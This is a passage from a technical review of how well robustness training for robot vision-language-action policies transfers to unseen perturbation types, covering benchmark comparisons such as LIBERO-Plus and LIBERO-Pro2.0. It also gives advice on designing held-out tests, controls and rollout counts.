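The version of OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera scores 38.7%. Like OpenVLA-OFT_m, it trained on all four suites together, so the 17-point gap between them may come largely from the missing camera. A new arm pose changes the whole wrist image but only part of the outside image, so it could disrupt a policy more if the policy relies on its wrist camera. If so, training with a moved outside camera could lower scores on new starting poses by making the policy rely more on the wrist view. This would fit the 7-point drop in Libra-VLA's starting-pose score after it trained on the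 same data, but nobody has tested the explanation.

Moved targets are harder to assess because the layout score combines them with added distractors. Fei and colleagues chart the two separately for policies that had not trained on perturbed data. Several, including π0, lost little when extra objects appeared and much more when the target moved. The chart doesn't include OpenVLA-OFT+, whose layout score was 8.9 points higher than OpenVLA-OFT_m's and 3.4 points higher than OpenVLA-OFT's.

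If each sub-type makes up half of the layout tasks and success with moved targets didn't change, success with distractors must have risen by about 18 points over OpenVLA-OFT_m or 7 over OpenVLA-OFT. A 7-point rise is easy to believe because the policy trained on distractors, but an 18-point rise is possible only if OpenVLA-OFT_m failed at least 18% of the distractor tasks. Anyone with the results for individual tasks can check this without new rollouts, because the benchmark marks distractor scenes with an "add" suffix in the file name.

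### The same question in image recognition

Geirhos, Temme and colleagues (2018) found this problem in image recognition years earlier. In *Generalisation in Humans and Deep Neural Networks*, they trained networks on images with one kind of distortion and tested them on others. The networks beat people on the distortion they had trained on and did extremely badly on the rest. For example, salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, while uniform noise changes every pixel's brightness by a random amount. The two look much alike to people, but training on the first didn't prepare a network for the second.

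Later results were more encouraging. In *A Simple Way to Make Neural Networks Robust Against Diverse Image Corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) found that training with Gaussian noise improved recognition under many corruptions missing from the training images, once they had tuned the strength of the noise. Mintun and colleagues' distance measure helps explain why results vary, since classifiers generally did better on a corruption when something in their training had a similar effect on the image features. A single failed transfer test is weak evidence that two perturbation families have nothing in common, because the training may have used the wrong strength.

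Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023) studied how individual kinds of change affect robot imitation learning in *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*. They built a simulated benchmark of 19 tasks with 11 factors, such as lighting, table texture and camera position, and tested a real robot. Their main result is a ranking of the factors by difficulty. The ranking was consistent between the simulator and the robot, and new camera positions were among the hardest factors.

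They also found that random cropping, which shifts the training images slightly, helped with changes unrelated to position. So did visually varied demonstrations from other settings. Both findings make it plausible that training on one LIBERO-Plus family could help with another, but they don't show how much it would help.

### Two thirds of the gain after reinforcement learning

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Ways to Succeed*, trained π0 and π0.5 by reinforcement learning on part of LIBERO-Plus and tested them on other parts. Their method, DRIVE, gives a successful attempt extra reward if it differs from other attempts at the same task. Their baseline rewards only success, so its results better show the effect of perturbed training alone.

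For each suite, the policy trained on ten ordinary tasks and 240 perturbed variants of four sub-types: added distractors, moved targets, new scene textures, and new table or floor surfaces. The held-out test included new values of these sub-types, such as different distractors and textures, and tasks from five families left out of training: camera, starting pose, language, lighting and noise. The table shows how much the baseline gained over the checkpoint it started from. Li and colleagues don't calculate the ratios, which can be derived from the published scores.

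| Policy and suite | Gain on trained conditions (points) | Gain on held-out conditions (points) | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, Spatial | 56.4 | 34.1 | 0.60 |
| π0, Object | 28.8 | 25.8 | 0.90 |
| π0, Goal | 37.2 | 23.8 | 0.64 |
| π0, Long | 36.0 | 21.6 | 0.60 |
| **π0, average** | **39.6** | **26.3** | **0.66** |
| π0.5, Spatial | 12.0 | 9.7 | 0.81 |
| π0.5, Object | 6.4 | 1.9 | 0.30 |
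| π0.5, Goal | 11.6 | 7.2 | 0.62 |
| π0.5, Long | 38.4 | 27.0 | 0.70 |
| **π0.5, average** | **17.1** | **11.5** | **0.67** |

The two averages are close, but results differ more between individual suites. The lowest ratio deserves little weight because the 6.4-point gain it is based on comes from 250 rollouts and has a margin of error of about 5 points.

The ratio of two thirds probably overstates how well robustness carries over to new kinds of change, mainly because the starting checkpoints were weak. Before reinforcement learning, π0 succeeded in only 28.2% of the trained conditions. The ordinary fine-tuned π0 that Fei and colleagues tested reached 94.2% on LIBERO and 53.6% on all of LIBERO-Plus. Li and colleagues' π0 scored 46.6% on the held-out conditions even after its 26-point gain. The two tests have different mixtures of tasks, but it seems likely that much of the gain came from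 learning to do the tasks at all.

Suppose a policy's success rate is $c \times r$, where $c$ is the chance that it can do the task in an ordinary scene and $r$ is the chance that the perturbation doesn't spoil the attempt. If practice raises $c$ and leaves $r$ alone, the transfer ratio is

$$T = \frac{r_{\text{held-out}}\,(c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}})}{r_{\text{trained}}\,(c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}})} = \frac{r_{\text{held-out}}}{r_{\text{trained}}}$$

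A policy that has learned no robustness can still score well above zero on perturbation types left out of training. For such a policy, the held-out score should stay at the same fraction of the trained-condition score throughout training. For π0, that fraction was 72% before reinforcement learning and 69% after. For π0.5, it fell from 91% to 86%.

These figures are close to what we would expect if the policies had only become better at the tasks. They don't rule out some transfer of robustness, because training on distractors and textures should also have raised $r$ for the trained conditions, which would lower the fraction. Scores on ordinary tasks alone, before and after training, would help separate the two effects, but Li and colleagues' trained-condition scores combine ordinary and perturbed tasks.

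The held-out scores also combine new values of the trained families, layout and background, with families left out of training. LIBERO-Plus has 7,429 tasks in the five untouched families, and 1,641 layout and background tasks would remain after removing the 960 training variants. If the held-out test used all of these, 82% of it came from untouched families. In that case, even if π0 gained the full 39.6 points on new values, it would have gained about 23 points on the untouched families, for a ratio of 0.59. If new values instead made up half of the test, the gain on untouched families would be only 13 points under the same assumption, for a ratio of 0.33. An average over five families could also hide one with no gain. Separate scores for each family would show how much π0 gained on each.

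Li and colleagues do give the composition of a similar test on RoboTwin 2.0, where 300 of the 500 held-out configurations for each task come from perturbation families left out of training. The ratios are 0.67 for π0 and 0.95 for π0.5. However, both policies had done slightly better on the held-out configurations than on the trained ones before reinforcement learning began, so this test was no harder than the training conditions, and a high ratio on it is unsurprising.

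On a third benchmark, ManiSkill3, the held-out changes cut success sharply, with ratios of 0.54 and 0.55. The held-out score of π0.5 also fluctuated between checkpoints, so its ratio depends partly on when training stopped.

Adding DRIVE's bonus raised the LIBERO-Plus averages by about 2 points on held-out conditions and 1 point on trained ones, for both policies. Li and colleagues propose that a policy with several ways of doing a task has alternatives when a change in the scene makes one fail. The larger gain on held-out conditions fits this explanation, but the bonus's effect is small compared with the gain from reinforcement learning itself.

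Li and colleagues took their training variants from the 10,030 tasks that Fei and colleagues reserved for testing. They kept their own training and test variants apart, so this doesn't affect their comparison, but nobody can fairly compare policies trained on these variants with other policies on the full benchmark.

### A prediction about which families would improve

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AXIS*, stated in advance which perturbation families they expected to improve most. They had volunteers steer a simulated arm through a web browser, which produced 50,129 demonstrations of 207 tasks. They then rendered the demonstrations in another simulator with varied cameras, lighting, textures and object layouts. They trained π0.5 on this data, fine-tuned it on ordinary LIBERO, and compared it on LIBERO-Plus with a π0.5 that had only the LIBERO fine-tuning.

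Zhao and colleagues expected the strongest relative gains on camera, lighting, texture and layout perturbations, because their augmentation targeted those families. The table compares this expectation with the results. The published percentages match whole numbers of successes out of 54 to 80 rollouts per family, and the last column gives these counts.

| Family | Larger gain expected? | LIBERO only (%) | AXIS, then LIBERO (%) | Change (points) | Implied rollouts |
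|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | Yes | 72.5 | 83.8 | +11.3 | 80 |
| Lighting | Yes | 98.2 | 96.5 | −1.7 | 57 |
| Background texture | Yes | 94.4 | 98.1 | +3.7 | 54 |
| Object layout | Yes | 82.9 | 85.5 | +2.6 | 76 |
| Sensor noise | No | 82.5 | 96.2 | +13.7 | 80 |
| Robot starting state | No | 74.4 | 78.2 | +3.8 | 78 |
| Language | No | 89.6 | 88.3 | −1.3 | 77 |

The prediction held for the camera family but for little else. The four families on the list gained 4.0 points on average, and the three others gained 5.4. Lighting had almost no room to improve, so its result isn't a fair test, but the largest gain came from sensor noise. In their discussion, Zhao and colleagues include noise among the gains they expected from their augmentation. They also write that language performance improved, although their table shows a small drop.

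The policy improved most on noise, a family that the augmentation didn't target, but this may not be evidence of transfer. The AXIS training stage also randomly changed the brightness, contrast and saturation of the images. Fog, one of the LIBERO-Plus noise types, lowers contrast and saturation, so noise may not have been entirely new to the policy. The policy had also practised 207 additional tasks, which could help under any perturbation.

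The implied sample is 502 rollouts in total, about a twentieth of the benchmark. The camera gain is nine more successes, and the layout gain is two. If the rollouts are independent, noise is the only family whose change exceeds its margin of error, so the ranking of the others could easily differ in a larger test. The overall improvement, from 83.9% to 88.8%, is 4.9 points, with a margin of error of about 4.2 points. Zhao and colleagues' headline figure of 5.8% is the same improvement relative to the starting score.

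They also trained a control on an equal number of demonstrations from RoboCasa365, another simulated dataset. The control scored 57.5%, far below the policy that skipped the extra stage. This shows that more simulated data doesn't always help, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the augmentation, because the tasks and demonstrations also differ. Training on the AXIS demonstrations once with the camera variation and once without it would test the prediction much more directly.

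### PerturBot's separate fixes

PerturBot's failure rates on a real robot suggested that each change to its training data helps mostly with the failure it targets. Liu and colleagues also scored the policies separately on visual, language and motor edits, using their measure, on which a policy can't score well by ignoring its input.

| Training change | Visual score | Language score | Motor score |
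|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Distractors in the wrist view | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| More detailed instructions | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Relabelled random and failed attempts | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.44 |

Each change raised its own score by 0.23 to 0.25 and the other two by 0.01 to 0.03, which is within their margins of error. The transfer ratio for these scores is about 0.1. Yet each change also raised task success by 10 to 14 points over ordinary fine-tuning. If Liu and colleagues had reported only task success, readers could easily have concluded that any of the three changes made the policy more robust in general. But the three types of edit are very different, so transfer between a camera change and a lighting change might well be higher.

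PerturBot's simulated test is closer to the LIBERO-Plus question. On RoboTwin 2.0, Liu and colleagues trained a policy without the benchmark's randomized demonstrations, then tested it with randomized textures, lighting, clutter, table height and instruction wording. It succeeded in 58.2% of rollouts, compared with 46.0% for π0.5 trained on the ordinary demonstrations alone. In ordinary scenes, its success rate was only 2.7 percentage points higher than π0.5's.

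Adding the randomized demonstrations to π0.5's training raises its score in randomized scenes by 30.8 points, to 76.8%. PerturBot's lead of 12.2 points over π0.5 trained without them is about 40% of that gain. But the π0.5 scores come from another group, so a difference in training recipe may explain part of the lead. Liu and colleagues also tested their own recipe without the wrist-view distractors, and the score fell from 58.2% to 49.8%. That 8.4-point drop is more reliable evidence that the distractors helped, though the gain could come mostly from cluttered scenes, which resemble the distractors used in training. A separate score for scenes that change only the lighting or table height would show whether the distractors also helped with new kinds of change.

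### Leaving out one type at a time

The cleanest way to measure transfer is to leave one type of perturbation out of training and then test on it. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this in *World Models Dream of Success* with a world model, which predicts the results of a robot's actions. They measured prediction accuracy, so their results are only indirect evidence about whether a policy would complete more tasks.

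The model Xu and colleagues studied tends to predict success even for actions that fail. To correct this, they altered the actions in successful LIBERO demonstrations, for example by loosening the grip or tilting the wrist. They ran the altered actions in the simulator to see which failed, then trained the model on the results. For the transfer test, they removed all the altered demonstrations of one type and trained two new models on the rest. The table shows how often each model predicted a value above 0.5 for failing actions of the missing type, which Xu and colleagues count as predicting success. It combines their two groups of failures.

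| Type left out of training | Failures tested | Original model (%) | Two retrained models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grip too weak | 56 | 71 | 36 and 29 |
| Object released too early | 67 | 72 | 33 and 40 |
| Gripper oscillates on contact | 32 | 72 | 56 and 63 |
| Wrist tilted | 57 | 68 | 72 and 72 |

A fifth type, in which the object slips while the arm carries it, had only seven failures, too few to be informative.

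When altered demonstrations of weak grips or early releases were left out of training, errors on the missing type still fell by about half. Both failures end with the robot no longer holding the object, so training on one probably taught the model to recognize the other. Errors didn't fall at all for tilted wrists, which nothing else in the set resembles. When Xu and colleagues included tilted wrists in training, the share of wrist-tilt failures that the model rated as successes fell from 93.9% to 24.5% in a separate test, so the model could evidently learn this type but needed examples of it.

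This agrees with the image-recognition work, where transfer also depended on similarity. For LIBERO-Plus, it suggests that an average over several held-out families could be misleading, because one family that closely resembles a trained one could account for most of the gain.

Even for grips and releases, the size of the improvement is uncertain. Altered versions of the same source demonstrations could remain in training, so the starting scenes weren't always new. Xu and colleagues warn that a model can also make fewer of these errors by predicting failure more often for every action, including successful ones. On LIBERO's Long suite, their repaired model rated only 2.5% of failing actions as successes, but it also rated 99.4% of successful actions as failures. They don't report how the models in the leave-one-out test rated successful actions, so some of the apparent transfer could be a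 general shift towards predicting failure.

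## Testing on a different benchmark and on new tasks

A test on perturbation types left out of training still uses scenes and settings chosen by the people who made the training data. A benchmark built by another group is a more independent check. On the *LIBERO-Pro2.0* leaderboard, OpenVLA-OFT+ does no better than the versions of OpenVLA-OFT that never trained on perturbed data.

### Eight tasks and 42 changes

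The eight test tasks, two drawn at random from each LIBERO suite, include putting a bowl in a drawer and putting two moka pots on a stove. The 22 changes made before a rollout include moved objects, new table textures and a constant delay in the robot's control. The 20 changes made during a rollout include a frozen camera image and a repeated old command.

The published scores are consistent with 30 rollouts per task for each change, or about 10,000 per policy. All three versions of OpenVLA-OFT had already been trained on these eight tasks without the changes, so only the changes could be new to them.

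| Test | OpenVLA-OFT (%) | OpenVLA-OFT_m (%) | OpenVLA-OFT+ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The eight tasks, unchanged | 97.1 | 92.5 | 92.1 |
| 22 changes made beforehand | 58.9 | 59.3 | 59.2 |
| 20 changes made during the rollout | 64.6 | 64.3 | 63.8 |
| LIBERO-Plus, for comparison | 69.6 | 67.9 | 79.5 |

The differences in the middle two rows have a margin of error of less than 2 points, so an advantage of 11.6 points would have been obvious. The first row also gives a score for OpenVLA-OFT+ without perturbations, which is missing from Fei and colleagues' results. OpenVLA-OFT+ had one fewer success in 240 than OpenVLA-OFT_m, so the perturbed training apparently did not hurt the policy's performance on these ordinary tasks.

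The two models have equal averages, but their scores differ widely in some conditions. When the basket moves in the Object suite, OpenVLA-OFT+ succeeds in 63.3% of rollouts and OpenVLA-OFT_m in 6.7%. When irrelevant clutter appears in the Goal suite, OpenVLA-OFT+ succeeds in 55.0% and OpenVLA-OFT_m in 80.0%. One would expect the opposite pattern, because the LIBERO-Plus training set has plenty of added clutter and no moved baskets. Each of these scores comes from only two tasks, and the peculiarities of those tasks may explain much of the difference.

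### The matching families

Many of the 42 changes have no equivalent in the LIBERO-Plus training set, which could in principle explain the flat averages. The appendix gives scores for each change. For those that resemble a LIBERO-Plus family, the table shows the scores averaged over the four suites, with differences calculated before rounding.

| Change in LIBERO-Pro2.0 | OpenVLA-OFT_m (%) | OpenVLA-OFT+ (%) | Difference | Gain on the LIBERO-Plus family |
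|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera moved beforehand | 13.8 | 9.6 | −4.2 | +37.2 |
| Camera moved during the rollout | 50.4 | 45.0 | −5.4 | +37.2 |
| Contrast or scene colours | 87.9 | 93.8 | +5.8 | +2.2 (lighting) |
| Lighting during the rollout | 95.8 | 94.2 | −1.7 | +2.2 |
| Table texture | 93.3 | 90.8 | −2.5 | +2.9 |
| Image quality | 95.4 | 91.7 | −3.8 | +10.7 (noise) |
| Irrelevant clutter | 84.6 | 81.3 | −3.3 | +8.9 (layout) |
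| Objects similar to the target | 78.3 | 76.3 | −2.1 | +8.9 (layout) |
| Moved target | 47.1 | 45.0 | −2.1 | +8.9 (layout) |

If we exclude moved targets, which the LIBERO-Plus training set lacks, OpenVLA-OFT+ averages 72.8% on these changes and OpenVLA-OFT_m averages 74.9%, so OpenVLA-OFT+ has no advantage even where the training should have helped. The margin of error for a single row is roughly 4 to 9 points, and only the gain for contrast and the loss for a camera moved during the rollout exceed it.

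Several rows can't show much, because OpenVLA-OFT_m already succeeds in around 90% of the rollouts. The two benchmarks also define their families differently:

- LIBERO-Plus changes walls and floors as well as the table, while the texture change here affects only the work surface.
- The noise family in LIBERO-Plus consists of four blurs and fog. The image-quality change here also covers compression, random noise, bad exposure and missing depth readings.
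- LIBERO-Plus changes the colour and direction of the light for a whole rollout. Here the lighting change during a rollout is temporary, and the one made beforehand can also shift the colours of the scene.
- LIBERO-Plus combines distractors and moved targets in one layout score. It can also tilt or raise a target, whereas targets here only slide and turn on the table.

The camera rows matter most because camera perturbations accounted for half of the gain on LIBERO-Plus and there was plenty of room to improve. But the two benchmarks probably don't perturb the same camera. LIBERO-Plus moves only the external camera, while LIBERO-Pro2.0 chooses which cameras to perturb for each task and can also misalign the two cameras.

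When the new benchmark moves the camera before a rollout, the version of OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera succeeds in 65.0% of rollouts, compared with 15.4% for ordinary OpenVLA-OFT. On LIBERO-Plus, the ordinary version does better, with 56.4% compared with 10.4%. The simplest explanation is that the new benchmark often moves the wrist camera, which wouldn't affect a policy that doesn't use one.

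If that is right, the 37-point gain on LIBERO-Plus may be real for outside cameras but not extend to the wrist camera. The ability would then be narrower than "camera robustness" suggests, though this would matter little to someone worried only about the outside camera being bumped. Running OpenVLA-OFT+ on the eight tasks with only the outside camera moved would settle the question with little extra work.

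Another change cuts off one camera for part of the rollout. In the Object suite, the version without a wrist camera then succeeds in 28.3% of rollouts, so the camera cut off is probably the outside one in at least one of the two tasks. OpenVLA-OFT_m still succeeds in 70.0% of those rollouts, but OpenVLA-OFT+ succeeds in only 18.3%. This suggests that perturbed training made the policy rely more on its outside camera instead of teaching it to work from the wrist view. The evidence is thin, but no more direct test is available.

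### How much weight the comparison can bear

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* doesn't make this comparison. It lists OpenVLA-OFT+'s scores among those of ordinary VLAs without discussing them, and says in a table note that the model was trained on LIBERO-Plus data. Nobody has yet run further experiments to explain why the advantage is missing.

Eight tasks is also a very small sample. Thousands of rollouts make the averages precise for those tasks, but another eight tasks could give a different result. There is still only one OpenVLA-OFT+ checkpoint to test.

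A mistake in setting up the policy seems unlikely, because it scored 92.1% on the unchanged tasks. The two groups' setups could still differ in a subtler way, such as how they process images. The LIBERO-Pro2.0 team would rule this out if they ran the same checkpoint on LIBERO-Plus and got about 79.5%.

The averages also give every change equal weight, including some that no version of OpenVLA-OFT can handle, such as a constant control delay, where all three score 0.0%. Including such changes makes any difference between the policies' averages smaller, though an advantage on the changes that resemble LIBERO-Plus would still be visible.

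Even with these limits, the result is hard to reconcile with Fei and colleagues' claim of robustness to a wide range of unseen variations. A policy that robust should have gained at least a few points on a broad set of changes from another group. The result is much weaker evidence against the narrower claim that the policy can handle new settings of the changes in LIBERO-Plus.

### Training on some tasks and testing on others

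The π0.5 model that learned to get around obstacles came from a broader training experiment in LIBERO-Pro2.0. The experiment used 800 perturbed demonstrations covering five families of change, each introduced either before or during the rollout. Each of the ten resulting variants had ten demonstrations on each of eight training tasks. LIBERO-Pro2.0 fine-tuned π0.5 with LoRA for one pass over an even mixture of perturbed and ordinary demonstrations.

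The team then tested the policy under the same five families on the benchmark's eight evaluation tasks. Average success rose from 47.9% to 70.1%. The average weights the families equally, so each contributes a fifth of its own gain to the rise.

| Family | π0.5 (%) | After fine-tuning (%) | Gain | Points added to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved target | 61.9 | 68.8 | 6.9 | 1.4 |
| Moved destination | 71.0 | 73.2 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
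| Obstacle in the path | 19.8 | 96.3 | 76.5 | 15.3 |
| Camera calibration | 8.1 | 20.8 | 12.7 | 2.5 |
| Robot state | 78.7 | 91.7 | 12.9 | 2.6 |
| Average | 47.9 | 70.1 | 22.2 | 22.2 |

Obstacles supply 15.3 of the 22.2 points. Over the other four families, the average rises from 54.9% to 63.6%.

The obstacle result is impressive because the policy had no demonstrations of how to avoid an obstacle in the evaluation tasks. It might have simply learned to lift the object higher, which would work for most tasks if the obstacles are similar. Testing with obstacles of a new height or shape would show whether it can do more. A robot that shoves the obstacle aside could also count as a success.

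LingBot-VA, a policy that also learns to predict what will happen in the scene, gets a similar score without this training, averaging about 91% on the same obstacle tests. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* reports LingBot-VA's results on the main leaderboard but omits them from the table for the training experiment, where every policy without this training scores below 20% on obstacles.

π0.5 scored 71.0% on moved destinations before the training and 73.2% after it, so almost none of that robustness was newly learned, although the team cites the 73.2% as evidence that learned robustness "transfers well". In the camera family, the fine-tuned policy still does worse than OpenVLA-OFT, which scored 26.9% with no training on these changes. One possible reason is that only 160 of the demonstrations involved a moved camera, whereas Fei and colleagues collected 4,000.

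This experiment holds out tasks but not families. It tests whether a robot that has learned to carry a bowl around an obstacle can do the same with a box of cream cheese, which is useful to know because nobody can record every change for every task. But all five families were in the training data, so the 22-point gain doesn't show how the policy would handle a sixth. Testing the fine-tuned policy on the benchmark's 32 other changes, which were ready to run, would have answered that question.

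Even the tasks were only partly held out, because the ordinary half of the training mixture had 20 demonstrations of every LIBERO task, including the eight used for evaluation. The policy was therefore trained on each evaluation task in its usual form and had to combine that with what it had learned about the changes from other tasks. No control policy was trained on ordinary demonstrations alone, so extra training on the evaluation tasks could explain some of the smaller gains, though it can hardly explain the obstacle gain.

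### Which mixture to train on

*RoboPRO* (Li, Eret and colleagues, 2026) compared training mixtures more directly. Its benchmark has 80 tasks for a simulated two-armed robot in furnished rooms. A motion planner supplied 16,000 demonstrations, half in clean scenes and half in scenes with 6 to 15 obstacles placed where the arms need to move.

They trained π0.5 on four selections of this data and tested each policy on 12 tasks of medium difficulty. They counted a success as collision-free if the robot didn't noticeably move any other object or press hard on the furniture.

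| Training data | Demonstrations | Clean scenes (%) | Cluttered scenes (%) | Cluttered, without collision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 8,000 | 71.2 | 23.8 | 15.8 |
| Cluttered only | 8,000 | 66.7 | 55.4 | 38.3 |
| Half of each | 8,000 | 77.9 | 50.2 | 36.0 |
| Everything | 16,000 | 78.7 | 51.3 | 33.7 |

Adding clutter to the training data more than doubles success in cluttered scenes, while doubling the amount of data adds almost nothing. Li and colleagues also see a trade-off, with clutter-only training doing best in clutter and mixed training doing best overall. The evidence for this trade-off is weaker, because each score comes from 240 rollouts and the clutter-only policy's 5-point lead over the half-and-half policy in cluttered scenes is well within the margin of error.

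Training on a mixture sacrifices little performance in either kind of scene, but the gain is mostly on new samples from a familiar range. The test clutter has the same range of densities as the training clutter, and the same procedure places the obstacles in both. These results therefore don't show whether a mixture is a safe choice for other kinds of clutter.

The policy trained on everything succeeded in 51.3% of cluttered rollouts, but the collision column shows that about a third of those successes involved a collision. Success rate doesn't measure this, so a developer who tuned the training mixture for success alone could end up with a robot that finishes more tasks but also knocks over more bottles.

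RoboPRO also tests perturbations, but only on policies trained on the full dataset, so it can't show which mixture helps against them. On average, π0.5 did equally well with unfamiliar objects and surfaces, and its success rate was 4 points higher with blur, lighting changes and shifted images, though that may be chance. The image changes are mild. For example, the blur has a standard deviation of 0.5, compared with 1 to 10 for the Gaussian blur in LIBERO-Plus, and no test moves the camera to a new viewpoint.

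Rewording the instructions had a larger effect. Each task had 20 paraphrased instructions in training, mostly simple synonyms. The test used 50 harder paraphrases in five styles, including some that called bread "the baked item". Success fell by 7 points for π0.5, 6 for π0 and 8 for X-VLA. Training on easy rewordings evidently doesn't fully prepare a policy for harder ones. We can't tell how much it helped without a policy trained on a single wording per task for comparison.

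### What fine-tuning takes away

A policy can also do badly on new tests because fine-tuning has damaged abilities it already had. *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (Yadav, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studied this with small sets of demonstrations recorded in one setting. As π0 was fine-tuned on a new LIBERO task, it got better at that task but steadily worse at others it had known. With enough training, it got worse at the new task too. A lower learning rate slowed the forgetting, but the policy then did worse on variations of the new task.

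Their remedy is to average the model's weights from before and after fine-tuning:

$$\tilde{\theta} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, every weight lies halfway between its old and new values. Merging takes no extra training, and the merged model runs at the same speed. Fine-tuning moves the weights along a curved path and the average lies off it, so merging is not equivalent to stopping the training early.

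Yadav and colleagues tested this on a real arm that had to wipe a whiteboard or put plates in a rack. In the same setting as the demonstrations, ordinary fine-tuning methods succeeded about 70% to 80% of the time. With new objects, backgrounds or camera views, their success rate fell to between 30% and 50%. In these new conditions, the merged policies succeeded over 60% of the time on the plates and nearly 80% on the whiteboard. They also did about as well as the original model on 44 other tests.

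They chose $\alpha$ using one changed scene and reported results on two others, which is better practice than choosing it on the test scenes. Each policy had only ten trials per evaluation, with partial credit for unfinished attempts, so the percentages are rough.

The improvement was smaller in LIBERO. Yadav and colleagues attribute this to the starting model, which had trained on only 5,300 LIBERO trajectories, while the model on the arm had trained on at least 76,000 varied real ones. To check this, they pretrained models on different amounts of real data and found that merging helped more in new conditions when the original model had trained on more data. This makes sense if merging mostly recovers abilities the original model already had. In LIBERO, merging only the language model's weights worked about as well as merging all the weights.

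Training on perturbed data is different because the new demonstrations are much more varied. OpenVLA-OFT+ shows no clear loss on ordinary tasks, but Libra-VLA got worse with new starting poses and reworded instructions after training on the LIBERO-Plus data. Merging the weights from before and after the perturbed training might recover some of that loss. A developer could average them at a few values of $\alpha$ and check whether the model keeps its camera gain while recovering its other scores. This would require only rollouts, and nobody appears to have published the result.

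## Designing a held-out test and reporting the result

The best time to plan a held-out test is before anyone generates training data, because once a policy has trained on every perturbation family, the developer can't hold one out without retraining. The plan should start from a one-sentence claim, because a test that suits "the robot still works after someone bumps its camera" is of little use for "the robot copes with unfamiliar conditions".

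### What to hold out

| Held out | Example | What the test detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | Train with the camera up to 45° away, test at 60° | A close fit to the trained settings | Every other kind of change |
| A family | Train without any camera changes | Gains limited to practised kinds of change | Help from a similar family left in training |
| Tasks | Perturb 32 tasks in training, test on eight others | Responses learned only for particular tasks | New kinds of change |
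| Timing | Train with the bowl moved beforehand, test with it moved mid-reach | Failure to react during an attempt | New kinds of change |
| Combinations | Train on fog and moved cameras separately, test them together | Gains that depend on one change at a time | Anything absent from training |

Only a test on a held-out family of perturbations directly supports a claim about robustness to unfamiliar kinds of change. Holding out a family takes an extra training run, while holding out values adds almost no work.

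A policy's success can depend on when a change happens. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, the policy LingBot-VA succeeded in 56.7% of rollouts when the destination moved before the start and 29.2% when it moved during the rollout. For camera changes, it succeeded in 6.3% when the change came before the start and 60.8% when it came during the rollout, though the two versions may differ in strength as well as timing. In the same paper, pausing the robot after each change raised average success by 19 to 28 points for four of five policies. If many of the changes wear off by themselves, a policy could do well by waiting, so some should last until the end of the rollout.

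Within a family, test scenes should not closely resemble training scenes. In their reinforcement-learning experiments on LIBERO-Plus, Li and colleagues split distractors by object and backgrounds by texture, so that none appeared in both training and test. They also ran every policy from the same fixed starting state in each test scene. For a continuous setting such as camera angle, a developer can leave a gap between the training and test ranges. Developers should also report results on new values and new families separately, which Li and colleagues did not do.

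Developers also need a third set of scenes for choosing the training length, learning rate and checkpoint. Li and colleagues trained for between 100 and 400 epochs, depending on the policy and suite. Developers who use held-out scores to make these choices gradually fit the policy to the held-out set.

### Rotating the held-out family

The result of a test with one held-out family depends heavily on which family is chosen. A developer can instead hold out each family in turn. The LIBERO-Plus training set has six families, so this would take six training runs, each on five families. None of the runs would include new starting poses. Every run should use the same number of training steps and trajectories. The held-out gain for each family is the score on that family of the policy trained without it, minus the score of a control policy trained on ordinary demonstrations.

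Six runs at the scale of OpenVLA-OFT+ would be expensive, but leaving out two kinds of perturbation at a time cuts the number to three. Each policy would then train on less varied data, however, so the result may understate how well training on the full set would transfer.

A held-out family may not be new to the policy, because perturbation families overlap. LIBERO-Plus puts fog in the noise family, but fog lowers contrast much as a change in lighting can. The categories in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* overlap even more. A camera moved before the rollout falls under "observation" and one moved during the rollout falls under "environment", so a developer who held out the whole observation category would still be training on moving cameras.

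Rotation can measure this overlap. Suppose one policy trains without noise, and another trains without noise or lighting. If the first does much better on foggy images, the lighting data probably helped it with fog. The same comparison works for any two families that a developer suspects are too similar.

### Keeping the test from becoming a target

A published held-out set becomes a target once people compete on it. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* drew its eight evaluation tasks at random and published the seed, 142. This protects against favouritism in the choice of tasks, but every developer now knows which tasks to train for.

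| Choice | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the exact scenes | Broken scenes, since anyone can inspect them | Later tuning to those scenes |
| Publish the generator and draw new scenes each time | Memorised scenes and lucky checkpoints | Tuning to the known families and ranges |
| Keep a family secret | Tuning to the published families | Leaks through repeated submissions |
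| Replace families at intervals | Tuning that built up on the old ones | Progress over time, unless someone reruns old policies |

Even a secret test becomes less reliable as submissions accumulate, because the best of many scores is partly luck. Suppose 20 equally good checkpoints, each with a true success rate of about 70%, are scored on a secret test with 500 rollouts. If their errors are independent, the best score will be 3.8 percentage points too high on average. Whoever runs the test should therefore limit submissions.

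For most groups, a sensible compromise is to draw new scenes for every evaluation and have a colleague who doesn't train policies withhold one family. Before training starts, the colleague can publish a cryptographic hash of the test file, a short code that would change if anyone edited the file. Releasing the file after the test then proves that nobody adjusted it to suit the result.

### Which controls to run

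Each control guards against a different mistake:

- Rerun the baseline on the same new scenes. This removes any advantage from choosing test tasks that the old policy failed.
- Train a copy for equally long on ordinary demonstrations, to measure the effect of extra practice.
- Train another copy on all the families, including the held-out one. If even direct training adds only two points, a held-out gain near zero means little.
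- Test every policy in ordinary scenes, to catch losses that an average over perturbed scenes would hide.
- Have a person, a planner or another policy solve each held-out scene at least once, to catch impossible tasks.
- Repeat the main training run with other random seeds, to show how much the gain varies.

A group that can afford only one extra training run should choose the copy trained on ordinary demonstrations.

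### How many rollouts, and how many families

With 1,550 rollouts at a success rate of 30%, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{1{,}550}} \approx 0.023$$

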